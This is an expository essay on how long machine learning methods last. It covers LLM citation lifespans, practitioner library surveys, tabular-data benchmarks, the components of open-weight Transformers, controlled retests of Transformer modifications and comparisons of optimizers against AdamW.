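Researchers often cite a method they haven't used. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) examined papers citing 62 language models released between 2019 and 2023. A language model classified each paper, based on the sentences around the citation, as either using the cited model to produce a scientific result or only mentioning it. It classified 22,504 of the 108,514 papers, or about 21 per cent, as using the model. On a sample labelled by hand, this cautious classifier found only 58 per cent of the sentences that described use and wrongly marked 6 per cent of background sentences as use.

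Trišović then divided each model's yearly number of users by the number in its best year and fitted a curve of the form

c = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²,

where c is the scaled number of users and τ is the number of years since release. When β₂ is negative, the curve is an inverted U, which rises, peaks at τ = −β₁/(2β₂) and then falls. For all the models released in 2022, β₁ was 1.05 and β₂ was −0.26, which puts the peak at about two years. A model's lifespan is the time its curve stays at or above half its peak.

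Use of 57 models followed an inverted U, peaking within the years observed. Trišović excluded models whose use was still rising, because their peaks are not yet known, and a few whose curve was U-shaped. Models released in 2019 took an average of 4.0 years to peak, those from 2021 took 2.9 and those from 2023 took 1.5. Each later year of release was associated with a 27 per cent shorter time to peak and a 23 per cent shorter lifespan. Once release year was taken into account, a model's size, architecture and openness explained little of the difference in lifespan.

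The trend is more certain than its size. Trišović had only three yearly counts for the 2023 models, and a curve of this kind can pass exactly through any three points. Excluding models that were still rising also biases the newest group towards short lives, because a 2023 model that will peak in 2027 can't have a confirmed peak yet. This bias is limited, since only a handful of models fell outside the 57. But when Trišović kept only models with at least four years of data, the yearly reduction in time to peak shrank from 27 to 18 per cent.

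The study measures the lifespan of models, not techniques. Trišović left out attention variants and compression methods because scientists cite those as techniques and don't adopt them as research tools. Every model in the sample is also a Transformer, so whenever scientists moved from one to another, they kept using the same technique. A technique can therefore last for decades even if the models built on it are replaced every two years.

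### What practitioners use

Surveys of practitioners have found older methods in wide use long after deep learning became famous. Seven years after a neural network won the ImageNet contest, Kaggle's *State of Data Science and Machine Learning 2019* (2019), a survey by a company that hosts data science competitions, found that linear regression, decision trees and other simple methods dominated despite the power of more complex ones. JetBrains' *Data Science*, a survey by a company that makes programming tools, also found regression and tree-based methods in wide use, although most respondents used neural networks too.

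More recent surveys cover software libraries. The most useful comparison is between scikit-learn, which mostly contains older methods such as regression, support vector machines and random forests, and PyTorch, which is used to build neural networks. Kaggle (2022) surveyed 23,997 people in 173 countries. Among the nearly 2,000 who worked as data scientists, scikit-learn was the most popular machine learning library, and use of PyTorch was growing steadily.

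By late 2024 the two were almost level. JetBrains' *Python Developers Survey 2024 Results* covered more than 30,000 Python users, 38 per cent of whom trained machine learning models or used them to make predictions.

| Library | Main use | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | Regression, trees and other older methods | 67% | 68% |
| PyTorch | Neural networks | 60% | 66% |
| TensorFlow | Neural networks | 48% | 49% |
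| Hugging Face Transformers | Ready-made Transformer models | 22% | 28% |
| XGBoost | Gradient boosting | 22% | 23% |

PyTorch gained six points in a year without taking users from scikit-learn or XGBoost. Among PyTorch users, 73 per cent also used scikit-learn, and 75 per cent of XGBoost users also used PyTorch. At least over that year, practitioners were adding new methods while still using the old ones.

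The libraries people report using are only a rough guide to the techniques they use. Someone who trains a neural network in PyTorch may use scikit-learn only to split the data or calculate error rates, and a person who tries XGBoost once counts the same as one who relies on it every day. About 31 per cent of JetBrains' respondents had less than a year of professional coding experience, so some of their answers probably reflect what courses teach.

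### Trees and neural networks on tabular data

Older methods have held out longest on tabular data, but even there neural networks now match or beat gradient boosting in many tests.

Earlier comparisons often disagreed because they used few datasets. In *OmniTabBench*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) note that one well-known comparison used five and another eleven. They assembled 3,030 datasets and found that the ranking of methods could change considerably between random samples of fewer than 50.

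The comparison covered boosted trees, ordinary neural networks and TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. Users train the first two afresh on each table. TabPFN is a Transformer that its makers have already trained on millions of synthetic tables. A user gives it a new table with some of the answers filled in, and it predicts the rest without further training. Of the 1,815 datasets small enough for TabPFN, it came first on 34.5 per cent, the neural networks on 33.9 per cent and the boosted trees on 31.6 per cent.

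The near tie probably understates how well TabPFN did. Jiang and colleagues took the best score in each family, which gave the trees and the ordinary networks several attempts per dataset and TabPFN only one. TabPFN also had the best average rank. But the researchers ran every method at standard settings, and careful tuning often improves boosted trees. The trees were also much faster than the ordinary networks and did best on irregular data with many extreme values.

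*Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 methods on 142 datasets, hand-picked from 1,128. Foundation models were competitive or better on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better on larger tables and on grouped data, where a model has to make predictions for new groups, such as a hospital with no patients in the training data. Two of the three foundation models didn't run on tables above 100,000 rows, so the researchers gave them the score of a basic random forest, which explains some of their weakness there. Some of the researchers worked for Prior Labs, the company that develops TabPFN, and so had no commercial reason to favour trees.

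Foundation models have improved quickly. In June 2025, *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark with a public ranking, showed the best neural networks matching or beating boosted trees after tuning, with foundation models ahead on small datasets. By November 2026, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), foundation models led that ranking, ahead of tuned trees. Some of them are slow, however, and the median time to predict 1,000 rows ranged from under 0.1 seconds to over 8 seconds among the ten best entries. At those speeds, checking a million transactions would take a bank less than two minutes with the fastest entry and more than two hours with the slowest.

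Gradient boosting is therefore no longer the most accurate choice for many small tables, but a team with millions of rows or little time still has good reason to start with it. The JetBrains survey is too old to show whether practitioners have begun to switch. A rater could call boosting obsolete based on the 2026 rankings, or still standard based on what companies run.

### Inside open-weight models

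Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained weights, and they usually publish a technical report, so outsiders can see which techniques they chose. The five models below were among the strongest open-weight models when they came out. The year listed after each technique is when researchers proposed it.

| Part | DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | Qwen3-235B (2025) | gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Kimi K2.5 (2026) | GLM-5 (2026) |
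|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | RMSNorm (2019) | RMSNorm (2019) | RMSNorm (2019) | RMSNorm (2019) | RMSNorm (2019) |
| Activation | SwiGLU (2020) | SwiGLU (2020) | SwiGLU (2020) | SwiGLU (2020) | SwiGLU (2020) |
| Position encoding | Rotary (2021) | Rotary (2021) | Rotary (2021) | Rotary (2021) | Rotary (2021) |
| Attention | Latent (2024), sparse (2025) | Grouped-query (2023) | Grouped-query (2023), local windows (2019) | Latent (2024) | Latent (2024), sparse (2025) |
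| Expert layers (2017) | 256 experts, 8 chosen, 1 always on | 128 experts, 8 chosen | 128 experts, 4 chosen | 384 experts, 8 chosen, 1 always on | 256 experts, 8 chosen, 1 always on |
| Optimizer | AdamW (2017) | Not stated | Not stated | Muon (2024), with a stabilising step (2025) | Muon (2024) |

RMSNorm simplifies layer normalization by dividing by the square root of the average squared value without first subtracting the average. SwiGLU replaces the simple on-off rule in the original feed-forward network. It transforms the input in two ways and multiplies the results, so one acts as a gate on the other. Rotary encoding marks word order by rotating the numbers for each token through an angle proportional to its position. When attention compares two tokens, the result depends on how far apart they are.

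Most newer attention variants save memory or computation. As a model generates text, it stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. In the original design, each of several attention heads running in parallel had its own keys and values. Grouped-query attention lets several heads share them, and latent attention stores them in compressed form. *GLM-5 Scales Up* explains that GLM-5's sparse attention reduces computation by processing only the most relevant parts of a long input.

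Expert layers replace one feed-forward network with many smaller ones and a router that picks a few for each token. Kimi K2.5, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses about 32 billion for each token. AdamW is a version of Adam that keeps weights small by pulling them gently towards zero in a separate step. Muon adjusts each update to a weight matrix so that no single direction dominates. Researchers have measured Muon's speed in controlled tests.

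All five developers chose RMSNorm, SwiGLU, rotary encoding and expert layers, which were introduced between 2017 and 2021. They differ mainly on attention and optimizers, where the main alternatives date from 2023 to 2025. This suggests that the field may take several years to settle on a component, but five models are too few to establish it.

The five choices aren't independent either. DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024, and the Kimi and GLM teams later adopted it. Once software and chips work well with a component, later teams have a reason to keep it even if an alternative is slightly better. Adoption therefore doesn't show whether these components beat their rivals in fair tests. The table also leaves out every normalization method, activation and position encoding that developers tried and dropped, so it doesn't give a survival rate.

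Model designs are still changing. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, compared ten open-weight releases from January and February 2026. Two of them, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Qwen 3.5, use ordinary attention in only a quarter of their layers. The other layers work much like recurrent networks but can be trained in parallel. If that approach spreads, a rater may have to move recurrence to the "revived after neglect" category. Newer models had also overtaken the five in the table by 30 April 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranked Kimi K2.6 and MiMo V2.5 Pro joint first, just ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

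### How much of the 2017 Transformer remains

The Transformer is standard practice, but most of its original parts have changed. The next table divides Vaswani and colleagues' 2017 design into twelve parts and compares them with those in the five models.

| Part of the 2017 design | In the five models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learned list of numbers for each token | Same | Unchanged |
| Residual connections | Same | Unchanged |
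| Mask that hides later tokens from earlier ones | Same | Unchanged |
| Final step that gives every possible next token a probability | Same | Unchanged |
| Attention formula | Qwen3 and gpt-oss adjust it | Modified |
| Separate keys and values for each attention head | Shared or compressed | Modified |
| One simple feed-forward network per layer | Many gated experts | Modified |
| Layer normalization after each operation | RMSNorm, mostly before it | Modified |
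| Sine and cosine waves added to mark position | Rotation, based on similar waves | Modified |
| Adam optimizer | AdamW or Muon, where stated | Modified |
| Encoder, and the decoder's attention to it | Absent | Gone |
| Dropout | Largely abandoned | Gone |

Four of the twelve parts (33 per cent) remain unchanged after nine years, and ten (83 per cent) remain if modified parts are included. These figures depend on how one divides the design. For example, the 2017 network used the same weights to read tokens and to predict them, and none of the five models does. Counting that as a thirteenth part would lower the unchanged share to 31 per cent. Treating the whole attention mechanism as one part would also change the figures.

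### Why the counts disagree

Citations, use in papers and use in products measure different things. In Trišović's count, nearly four in five papers that cited a language model hadn't used it. Researchers also cite a method to criticise it, to set it in context or to show that their own performs better.

Searches of titles and abstracts can also undercount the most successful methods. Few authors mention backpropagation in an abstract, because readers assume they trained their network that way. A method may therefore appear to decline just as it becomes standard. Trišović notes a similar problem with language models, which researchers may use as part of a larger system without citing them.

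New methods are also more likely to be published than routine uses of old ones. A company may run logistic regression on its sales figures every day for years, but a paper reporting that the model worked as expected would be hard to publish. Krauss, Rosenfeld and Bornmann (2026), in *The Rising Dominance of Methods Across Science*, classified more than 3 million articles from all fields and found that the share whose main contribution was a new method doubled from about 20 per cent in 1980 to 40 per cent in 2019. Methods papers made up between 30 and 50 per cent of articles at every citation level, from the top 1 per cent to the bottom 1 per cent, so many new methods attract little notice. If the number of methods that a field can use by default grows more slowly than the number it publishes, the survival rate will fall even if the new methods are as good as before.

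When one laboratory changes the optimizer for its main model, millions of people may soon use the result, but the number of papers using that optimizer will barely change. Muon was about a year old when Kimi's and GLM's developers adopted it for large models, and a survey of ordinary practitioners then would probably have found few users. Existing products can keep an old method in use long after researchers lose interest, because replacing a working system costs money and may introduce faults.

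The count of released models also has a large gap, because the developers of widely used closed models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini publish few details of how they built them. The open-weight table may describe those models well, since all the laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same pool of researchers, but outsiders can't check.

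## Retests of proposed changes to the Transformer

Leading open-weight models may share components partly because of convenience and imitation, so controlled retests give better evidence of whether those components work better than the alternatives. In two large retests of changes to the Transformer, one in 2021 and one in 2026, most of the changes brought no clear improvement.

### The 2021 retest

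In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang et al. (2021) investigated why so few of the many changes proposed to the Transformer since 2017 had caught on. The team, then at Google, rebuilt the changes in a single codebase and compared each with a baseline model of 223 million parameters, which had a 12-layer encoder and a 12-layer decoder. The baseline was close to the 2017 design, differing mainly in that it normalized the input to each block instead of the output and marked word order by the distance between tokens.

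The team first trained each model to fill in missing stretches of web text, using about 34 billion tokens. They then trained it further on three tasks: SuperGLUE, a set of language comprehension tests; XSum, which involves summarizing news articles; and WebQuestions, a set of factual questions to be answered without access to reference text. They also trained a new copy of each design from scratch to translate English into German. The five measures of quality were the results on these four tasks and the loss on the missing text, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability.

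The team kept the hyperparameters fixed and, where they could, kept either the number of parameters or the amount of computation roughly equal to the baseline's. They made an exception for ReZero and Fixup, two schemes for making deep networks easier to train, which did so badly with the usual optimizer that the team switched them to Adam. Both still did worse than the baseline.

A technique can also fail a retest because someone implemented it incorrectly. Fedus and colleagues therefore asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the code. Six replied, and all confirmed that the code was correct.

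To test whether tuning could help a modification that had done poorly, the team chose the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly and uses a rule to decide how many passes each token gets. Its inventors had reported better results than the ordinary Transformer. In the retest, its loss after 65,536 training steps was 2.40, compared with 2.182 for the baseline. The team then tried 25 configurations, varying the number of passes, the model's internal functions, its width and the learning rate schedule. Only two had a lower loss than the first attempt. The best reached 2.265, closing about three fifths of the gap, but it made two passes instead of 16 and so kept little of the repetition that defined the method.

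### Counting the winners of 2021

The main results table lists 51 variants besides the baseline. Fifteen of them, or 29 per cent, finished with a lower loss than the baseline, and only six, or 12 per cent, did better than it on all five measures.

| Variant | Loss (lower is better) | SuperGLUE | XSum | WebQuestions | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.838 | 71.66 | 17.78 | 23.02 | 26.62 |
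| GeGLU | 1.792 | 75.96 | 18.27 | 24.87 | 26.87 |
| ReGLU | 1.803 | 76.17 | 18.36 | 24.87 | 27.02 |
| SwiGLU | 1.789 | 76.00 | 18.20 | 24.34 | 27.02 |
| RMSNorm | 1.821 | 75.45 | 17.94 | 24.07 | 27.14 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 74.55 | 18.13 | 24.08 | 26.94 |
| Switch Transformer | 1.758 | 75.38 | 18.02 | 26.19 | 26.81 |

The six variants represent three ideas, since GeGLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU are all gated activations and the last two rows are both expert layers. The unsuccessful variants also overlap. For example, seven of the 51 variants are versions of one design, the Synthesizer. Counting ideas would therefore give a different success rate from counting variants.

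To estimate how much results varied by chance, the team ran each design five times for an eighth of the full training. The baseline's loss had a standard deviation of 0.005 across those runs. At that point, all six winners and two other variants were ahead of the baseline by more than twice that amount. The table does not include standard deviations for the task scores, so some of the smaller differences in those scores may be due to chance.

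The list of winners also depends on the baseline. In an appendix, the team repeated most of the experiment, without the translation task, on a baseline that differed only in learning its own position markers. Just three of the six earlier winners, GeGLU, SwiGLU and the Switch Transformer, beat this baseline on all four remaining measures. RMSNorm still had a lower loss than the baseline but scored slightly worse on all three tasks. Two versions of the Synthesizer that had missed the first list now beat the baseline on all four measures.

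Fedus and colleagues sorted the successful changes into three overlapping groups. The first group were small changes, such as a new activation or normalization. The second needed more parameters or time. The Switch Transformer had 1.1 billion parameters, five times as many as the baseline, although it did about the same amount of computation, and a method that mixed several output distributions trained over a third more slowly. The third group, which included expert layers and the Synthesizer, came from the codebase that the team used for the retest.

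The last group is hard to interpret because a technique may work best in the code where its inventors developed it. Some of the researchers who ran the retest also had a stake in techniques that did well. Noam Shazeer had proposed the gated activations, and he and William Fedus had helped to invent the Switch Transformer. However, gated activations and expert layers have since spread to models from rival companies with their own code, so an advantage in the original code can't fully explain their success.

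### The 2026 retest

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise at Tencent with a mostly newer set of changes. Their models had 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, about five and thirteen times as many as the 2021 baseline. They refer to 20 modifications, but one is the baseline, which leaves 19. Ten of these alter attention, three the feed-forward network, two the normalization and four the residual connections.

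The baseline was a decoder-only model that already contained SwiGLU and RMSNorm, two of the winners from 2021. Each model trained on 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was average accuracy on 12 tests of reading, knowledge and common sense.

To find the noise floor, the team trained the 1.2-billion-parameter baseline three times from different random starting points. The accuracies were 0.4820, 0.4815 and 0.4853, which gives a mean of 0.4829 and a standard deviation of 0.00208. They then gave each modification a z-score, its distance from the mean in standard deviations. For Softpick, a change to attention that scored 0.4922, the calculation is

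z = (0.4922 − 0.4829) / 0.00208 ≈ 4.47.

If the standard deviation is right, chance will give a change with no effect a z-score above 2 or below −2 about 5 per cent of the time. With 19 independent tests, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62 per cent. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying each p-value, the probability of getting a difference at least that large by chance, by 19. QK-Norm, which rescales the two sets of numbers that attention compares, had a z-score of 2.51 and a p-value of 0.012, which rose to 0.23 after correction, above the usual limit of 0.05.

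| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Modifications | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Better, even after correction | Softpick, HybridNorm | 2 |
| Better only before correction | QK-Norm, Sandwich Norm, ReLU², Selective Attention | 4 |
| No clear difference | GeGLU, DenseFormer and five others | 7 |
| Worse | Sigmoid attention, hyper-connections and four others | 6 |

HybridNorm, one of the two changes that still succeeded after correction, then failed to train at 3 billion parameters. It normalizes the input to attention but the output of the feed-forward network, and normalizing outputs can make deep networks unstable. Training collapsed between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three runs, each with a different random start. The success rate is 32 per cent before correction, 11 per cent after it, and 5 per cent if a change must also train at the larger size.

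The evidence for the two changes that passed the corrected threshold is weaker than the corrected figures suggest. With only three runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the estimate to six times it, and the z-scores ignore that uncertainty. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the order of the training data changed between runs. If the order stayed the same, the noise floor is probably too low. The team also ran Softpick three times, and a test that uses all six runs gives a p-value of 0.0053. That would be good evidence if Softpick were the only method tested, but correcting for 19 tests raises the p-value to 0.10, so the result is no longer significant.

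Seven candidates that had scored above the smaller baseline trained successfully at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the larger baseline too. Their average lead grew from 0.5 percentage points to 1.2. But the team trained the larger baseline only once, and if that run scored unusually low, it would exaggerate every candidate's lead. Softpick dropped from first place to sixth, while a combination of QK-Norm and GeGLU that had shown no clear gain at the smaller size came first.

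### Rankings at different sizes

An earlier experiment gives more evidence that a ranking of designs at one model size may not hold at another. Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, trained ten designs at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The next table shows the SuperGLUE scores of five of them. The column headings give the sizes of the standard Transformer, and some of the other designs had many more parameters.

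| Design | 60 million | 223 million | 738 million | 2.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Gated feed-forward network | 67.4 | 74.5 | 74.3 | 82.9 |
| Mixture of softmaxes | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Switch Transformer | 68.0 | 74.1 | 75.8 | 75.2 |

A different design leads in each of the first three columns. The Evolved Transformer, found by an automated search, was ahead of the standard design at the smallest of these sizes but more than three points behind at the largest. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the gated network trailed by four points in one column and led by more than one point in the next.

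Tay and colleagues found that the standard Transformer improved most steadily with added computation, and they advised caution about expensive runs with heavily altered attention. Their results would have been a poor guide to the future of expert layers. The Switch Transformer, which uses them, did slightly worse at its largest size than at its second-largest, yet expert layers are now common in the largest open-weight models. Tay and colleagues had warned that they scaled up the largest Switch model badly and that readers shouldn't judge the method by it.

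### When a good loss hides a bad model

Researchers often compare designs by their loss on held-out text because it is easy to measure. In 2021 it was a reasonable guide to performance on benchmarks. Across the variants, Fedus and colleagues found a rank correlation between loss and score of 0.87 for SuperGLUE and 0.69 for WebQuestions, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But there were large exceptions. Transparent attention, which adds weighted connections between the encoder's layers, had a loss only 2 per cent worse than the baseline's, but its SuperGLUE score was 17 points lower.

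Sigmoid attention was a similar case in 2026. Ordinary attention gives each available token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of token i = e^(xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(xⱼ),

where xᵢ is the score of token i. If one score is much higher than the rest, its weight comes close to 1, and the model can look up that single token. The sigmoid version turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. Zhao and colleagues then divided the result by the length of the sequence, 1,024 tokens, so no weight could exceed 1/1,024. Even if only one earlier word mattered, about a thousandth of its signal would get through unless other parts of the network grew to compensate.

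The sigmoid model's loss was only 2.4 per cent worse than the baseline's, probably because many words are easy to predict without looking up a particular earlier one. But average accuracy on the 12 tests fell from 48 to 32 per cent. The largest drop was on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage and usually needs information from much earlier in it. The baseline got 42 per cent right, and the sigmoid model got almost none.

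The paper describes losses of 3 to 8 points on each of the 11 tests other than LAMBADA. Together with the loss on LAMBADA, these would lower the average by at most 11 points, so they don't fully explain the drop.

The problem may also come from dividing by 1,024 rather than from the sigmoid. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would also keep the weights small at the start of training, but would still let a weight grow to nearly 1. The result is good evidence that loss can be misleading, but weaker evidence against sigmoid attention in general.

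AttnRes, a change to the residual connections that also failed in Zhao and colleagues' tests, had a loss 13 per cent worse than the baseline's, so ranking designs by loss would have ruled it out. They don't conclude that loss is always unreliable, but they recommend task scores particularly for changes to what attention passes on.

### Softpick and hyper-connections

Two of the methods in the 2026 retest differ from the published techniques whose names they carry. The first is Softpick, the only modification to pass both the corrected test and the larger training run. Zhao and colleagues took the ordinary softmax weight, subtracted 1/n, where n is the number of tokens, and replaced any negative result with zero. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, define the function as

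softpick(x)ᵢ = max(e^(xᵢ) − 1, 0) / Σⱼ |e^(xⱼ) − 1|.

The published version of Softpick gives zero weight to tokens whose score is zero or below, while the retested version gives zero weight to those whose softmax weight is at or below average. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and −1. Softmax would give them weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The published Softpick gives 0.73, 0.20 and 0, and the retested version gives 0.37, 0 and 0, so it also drops the second token.

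The 2026 paper says the original tests stopped at 340 million parameters, but Softpick's inventors, Zuhri and colleagues, also trained models with 1.8 billion. Softpick roughly matched softmax at the smaller size but did worse on every test at the larger one, scoring 44 per cent on LAMBADA against softmax's 49. They suggest that too many attention heads may have stopped contributing. By the end of training, 21 per cent of the heads in the larger model were inactive, compared with 9 per cent in the smaller one. The method that succeeded in the retest was therefore a related one, and the published Softpick has yet to pass a comparable test.

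Hyper-connections have the opposite problem, because the retest may have been too harsh on them. Where a residual connection carries one copy of the signal from layer to layer, hyper-connections keep several, called streams, and learn how to mix them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes the step as

X′ = BX + C·F(AX),

where X holds the streams, A combines them into the layer's input, F is the layer, C spreads its output across the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another. Zhao and colleagues left out the learned mixing at the layer's input. They built a simpler version with one ordinary stream and one that kept a running average of earlier outputs. It scored two points below the baseline and failed to train at 3 billion parameters.

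Two of their other claims don't fit the original papers: that DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections, and that the method's inventors reported their gains at that size. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) reports its gains on a model with 7 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) presents latent attention, expert layers and the prediction of several tokens at once as the main features of the model's design. DeepSeek adopted a form of hyper-connections only in the next generation, V4, and its report on that generation lists them among the upgrades over V3.

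That form fixes a weakness of the original. DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) reports large gains from plain hyper-connections but also severe instability. If B enlarged the signal by 5 per cent in each layer, the signal would be almost 19 times as large after 60 layers. DeepSeek therefore requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to add up to 1. B can then only average the streams, so repeated mixing can't enlarge the signal. The larger of the two V4 models, with 1.6 trillion parameters, uses this constrained version. The failure at 3 billion parameters fits DeepSeek's account of the unconstrained method, although the two groups tested different designs. On the five-outcome scale, plain hyper-connections are on their way to being absorbed.

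### Test results and later adoption

If controlled retests measure something useful, changes that do well in them should be adopted more often than changes that do poorly. The table compares the retest results with the designs of the five open-weight models from 2025 and 2026 and of DeepSeek-V4.

| Technique | Result in the retest | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 2021: better on all five measures | All six models |
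| RMSNorm | 2021: better on all five measures | All six models |
| Expert layers | 2021: better on all five measures | All six models |
| GeGLU and ReGLU | 2021: better on all five measures | None of the six |
| Separate weights for reading and predicting tokens | 2021: lower loss, mixed task scores | The five earlier models |
| Synthesizer, product key memory | 2021: lower loss in some versions, mixed task scores | None of the six |
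| QK-Norm | 2026: missed the corrected threshold | Qwen3, and a similar step in DeepSeek-V4 |
| Hyper-connections | 2026: worse, then failed to train | Constrained version in DeepSeek-V4 |
| Softpick | 2026: best at 1.2 billion parameters | None of the six |

The results of the 2021 retest matched later adoption well. All three ideas that won on every measure became standard practice. In adoption, GeGLU and ReGLU lost out only to SwiGLU, a close relative with almost the same scores. Apart from choices of depth, no variant that failed to lower the loss became a separate part of these models, although one of them, the Swish activation, serves as the gate inside SwiGLU.

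This agreement isn't fully independent evidence, because developers read the 2021 study and may have chosen SwiGLU and RMSNorm partly on its advice. The retest also couldn't include rotary encoding, which is now in all six models but appeared about two months too late.

The 2026 results match adoption less closely, though many of the methods are too recent to judge fairly. QK-Norm is the clearest mismatch. Developers use it mainly to keep training stable. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that normalizing the queries and keys stops attention scores from growing out of control, so its developers could drop another safeguard that the Muon optimizer had needed in earlier work. Such a technique can be useful even if it doesn't improve accuracy in runs that would have been stable anyway.

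A failure in 2026 can also mean that a change was only about as good as an earlier successful change already in the baseline. GeGLU beat the old activation in the 2021 retest but showed no clear difference in the 2026 retest, where the baseline used SwiGLU. The two results are consistent, since GeGLU and SwiGLU had been nearly tied in 2021.

### Objections to the retests

Neither team tuned the settings for each method. Critics could object that this favours the ordinary Transformer, because researchers have spent years refining its settings. Fedus and colleagues reply that a useful change should work without special tuning, and that if settings mattered so much, the fixed ones should have suited at least a few methods by chance. Zhao and colleagues add that tuning each method separately would bring back the unequal effort that a retest is meant to remove.

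These replies are reasonable if the goal is to find changes that other teams can adopt easily, but they don't show how good each method could become. The 2021 team seriously tried to tune only one of the methods that did poorly. In the 2026 retest, LayerScale, which multiplies each layer's output by learned factors that start at 0.0001, did clearly worse. The 2026 team concedes that those factors may have learned too slowly under the shared settings. Testing several starting values would have shown whether that was the cause.

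The choice of methods is also open to question. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they picked the methods by hand, and they limit their conclusion to that set. Three of the 19 are combinations involving QK-Norm, which the team also tested alone. Another, Softmax-Cap, limits attention scores that almost never reached the limit in these runs, so it was nearly a fourth copy of the baseline. Without those four, two of 15 methods survive correction, or 13 per cent instead of 11. The sample also excludes designs that abandon the Transformer and methods with no published results at 500 million parameters or more. The size requirement probably raises the success rate, because methods that fail in small experiments are seldom tested at that size.

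The objection about scale is harder to answer. The largest model in either retest had 3 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4's larger version has more than 500 times as many. Zhao and colleagues accept that some of the changes that failed in their tests might help in bigger models. Of the changes that clearly did worse than the baseline, the two that trained successfully at 3 billion parameters remained far behind, so large failures may carry over to bigger models better than the ranking of the successful changes. The team also used sequences of only 1,024 tokens. SSMax, which scored six points below the baseline, was designed to keep attention sharp over much longer texts, and these tests could not measure that benefit.

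Quality is only one reason to adopt a technique. Fedus and colleagues reported training speed beside the quality scores. RMSNorm ran about 5 per cent faster than the baseline, which may help explain its spread despite the weaker results in their appendix. Zhao and colleagues matched the computation per step and counted a collapsed run as a failure, but they gave no credit for making training more stable. Neither team scored the memory a model needs to generate text. Multi-query attention, which Shazeer proposed in 2019, saves much of that memory by letting all the attention heads share one set of keys and values. Neither retest included it as a candidate, but DeepSeek-V4 uses it to handle inputs of a million tokens.

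## Retests of optimizers and of methods in other areas

A team can change its optimizer without changing the network, so optimizers are easier to compare than the parts of a Transformer. Most language model developers have used AdamW for nearly a decade, although researchers have claimed that at least ten rivals are 1.4 to 3 times as fast. Most of that advantage disappeared in careful retests. Even so, developers have used one of the rivals, Muon, to train several of the largest open-weight models.

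### How AdamW and Muon update a network

After each batch of text, the training program computes a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v). It then updates the weight w by the rule

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w,

where η is the learning rate, ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero, and the last term is AdamW's separate pull towards zero. Dividing by √v evens out the steps. If one weight's gradient is steadily 0.1 and another's is steadily 0.001, the ratio is about 1 for both, so both move by about η. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while v doesn't, and the weight barely moves.

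AdamW adjusts each weight separately, although the weights in a layer act together as a matrix. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes the update for the whole matrix together. The update is also a matrix, and any matrix combines independent directions, each with a strength called its singular value. A few directions are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so 10, 1 and 0.1 would each become about 1, and the network also learns along the weaker directions.

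An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon approximates it by scaling the matrix down and applying a polynomial several times. The version in *DeepSeek-V4* makes ten passes. Each of the first eight more than triples very small singular values, and the last two replace each value s with 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, which turns 0.9 into 1.002.

SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, is closer to AdamW. It tracks how the rows and columns of the gradient vary together, rotates the gradient so that these patterns are nearly independent, applies Adam's rule, and rotates the result back (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026, *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*). SOAP needs much more memory than AdamW, while Muon needs less than AdamW because it keeps no average of the squared gradient.

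### Ten rivals against a tuned baseline

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025, revised October 2026), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared ten other optimizers with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They suspected that earlier teams had beaten a badly tuned AdamW. Many of those teams had copied their settings, including a learning rate of 0.0006, from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. When Wen and colleagues tuned only the learning rate on a model with 100 million parameters, AdamW trained it up to twice as fast. Another optimizer could therefore appear to double training speed without being better than a well-tuned AdamW.

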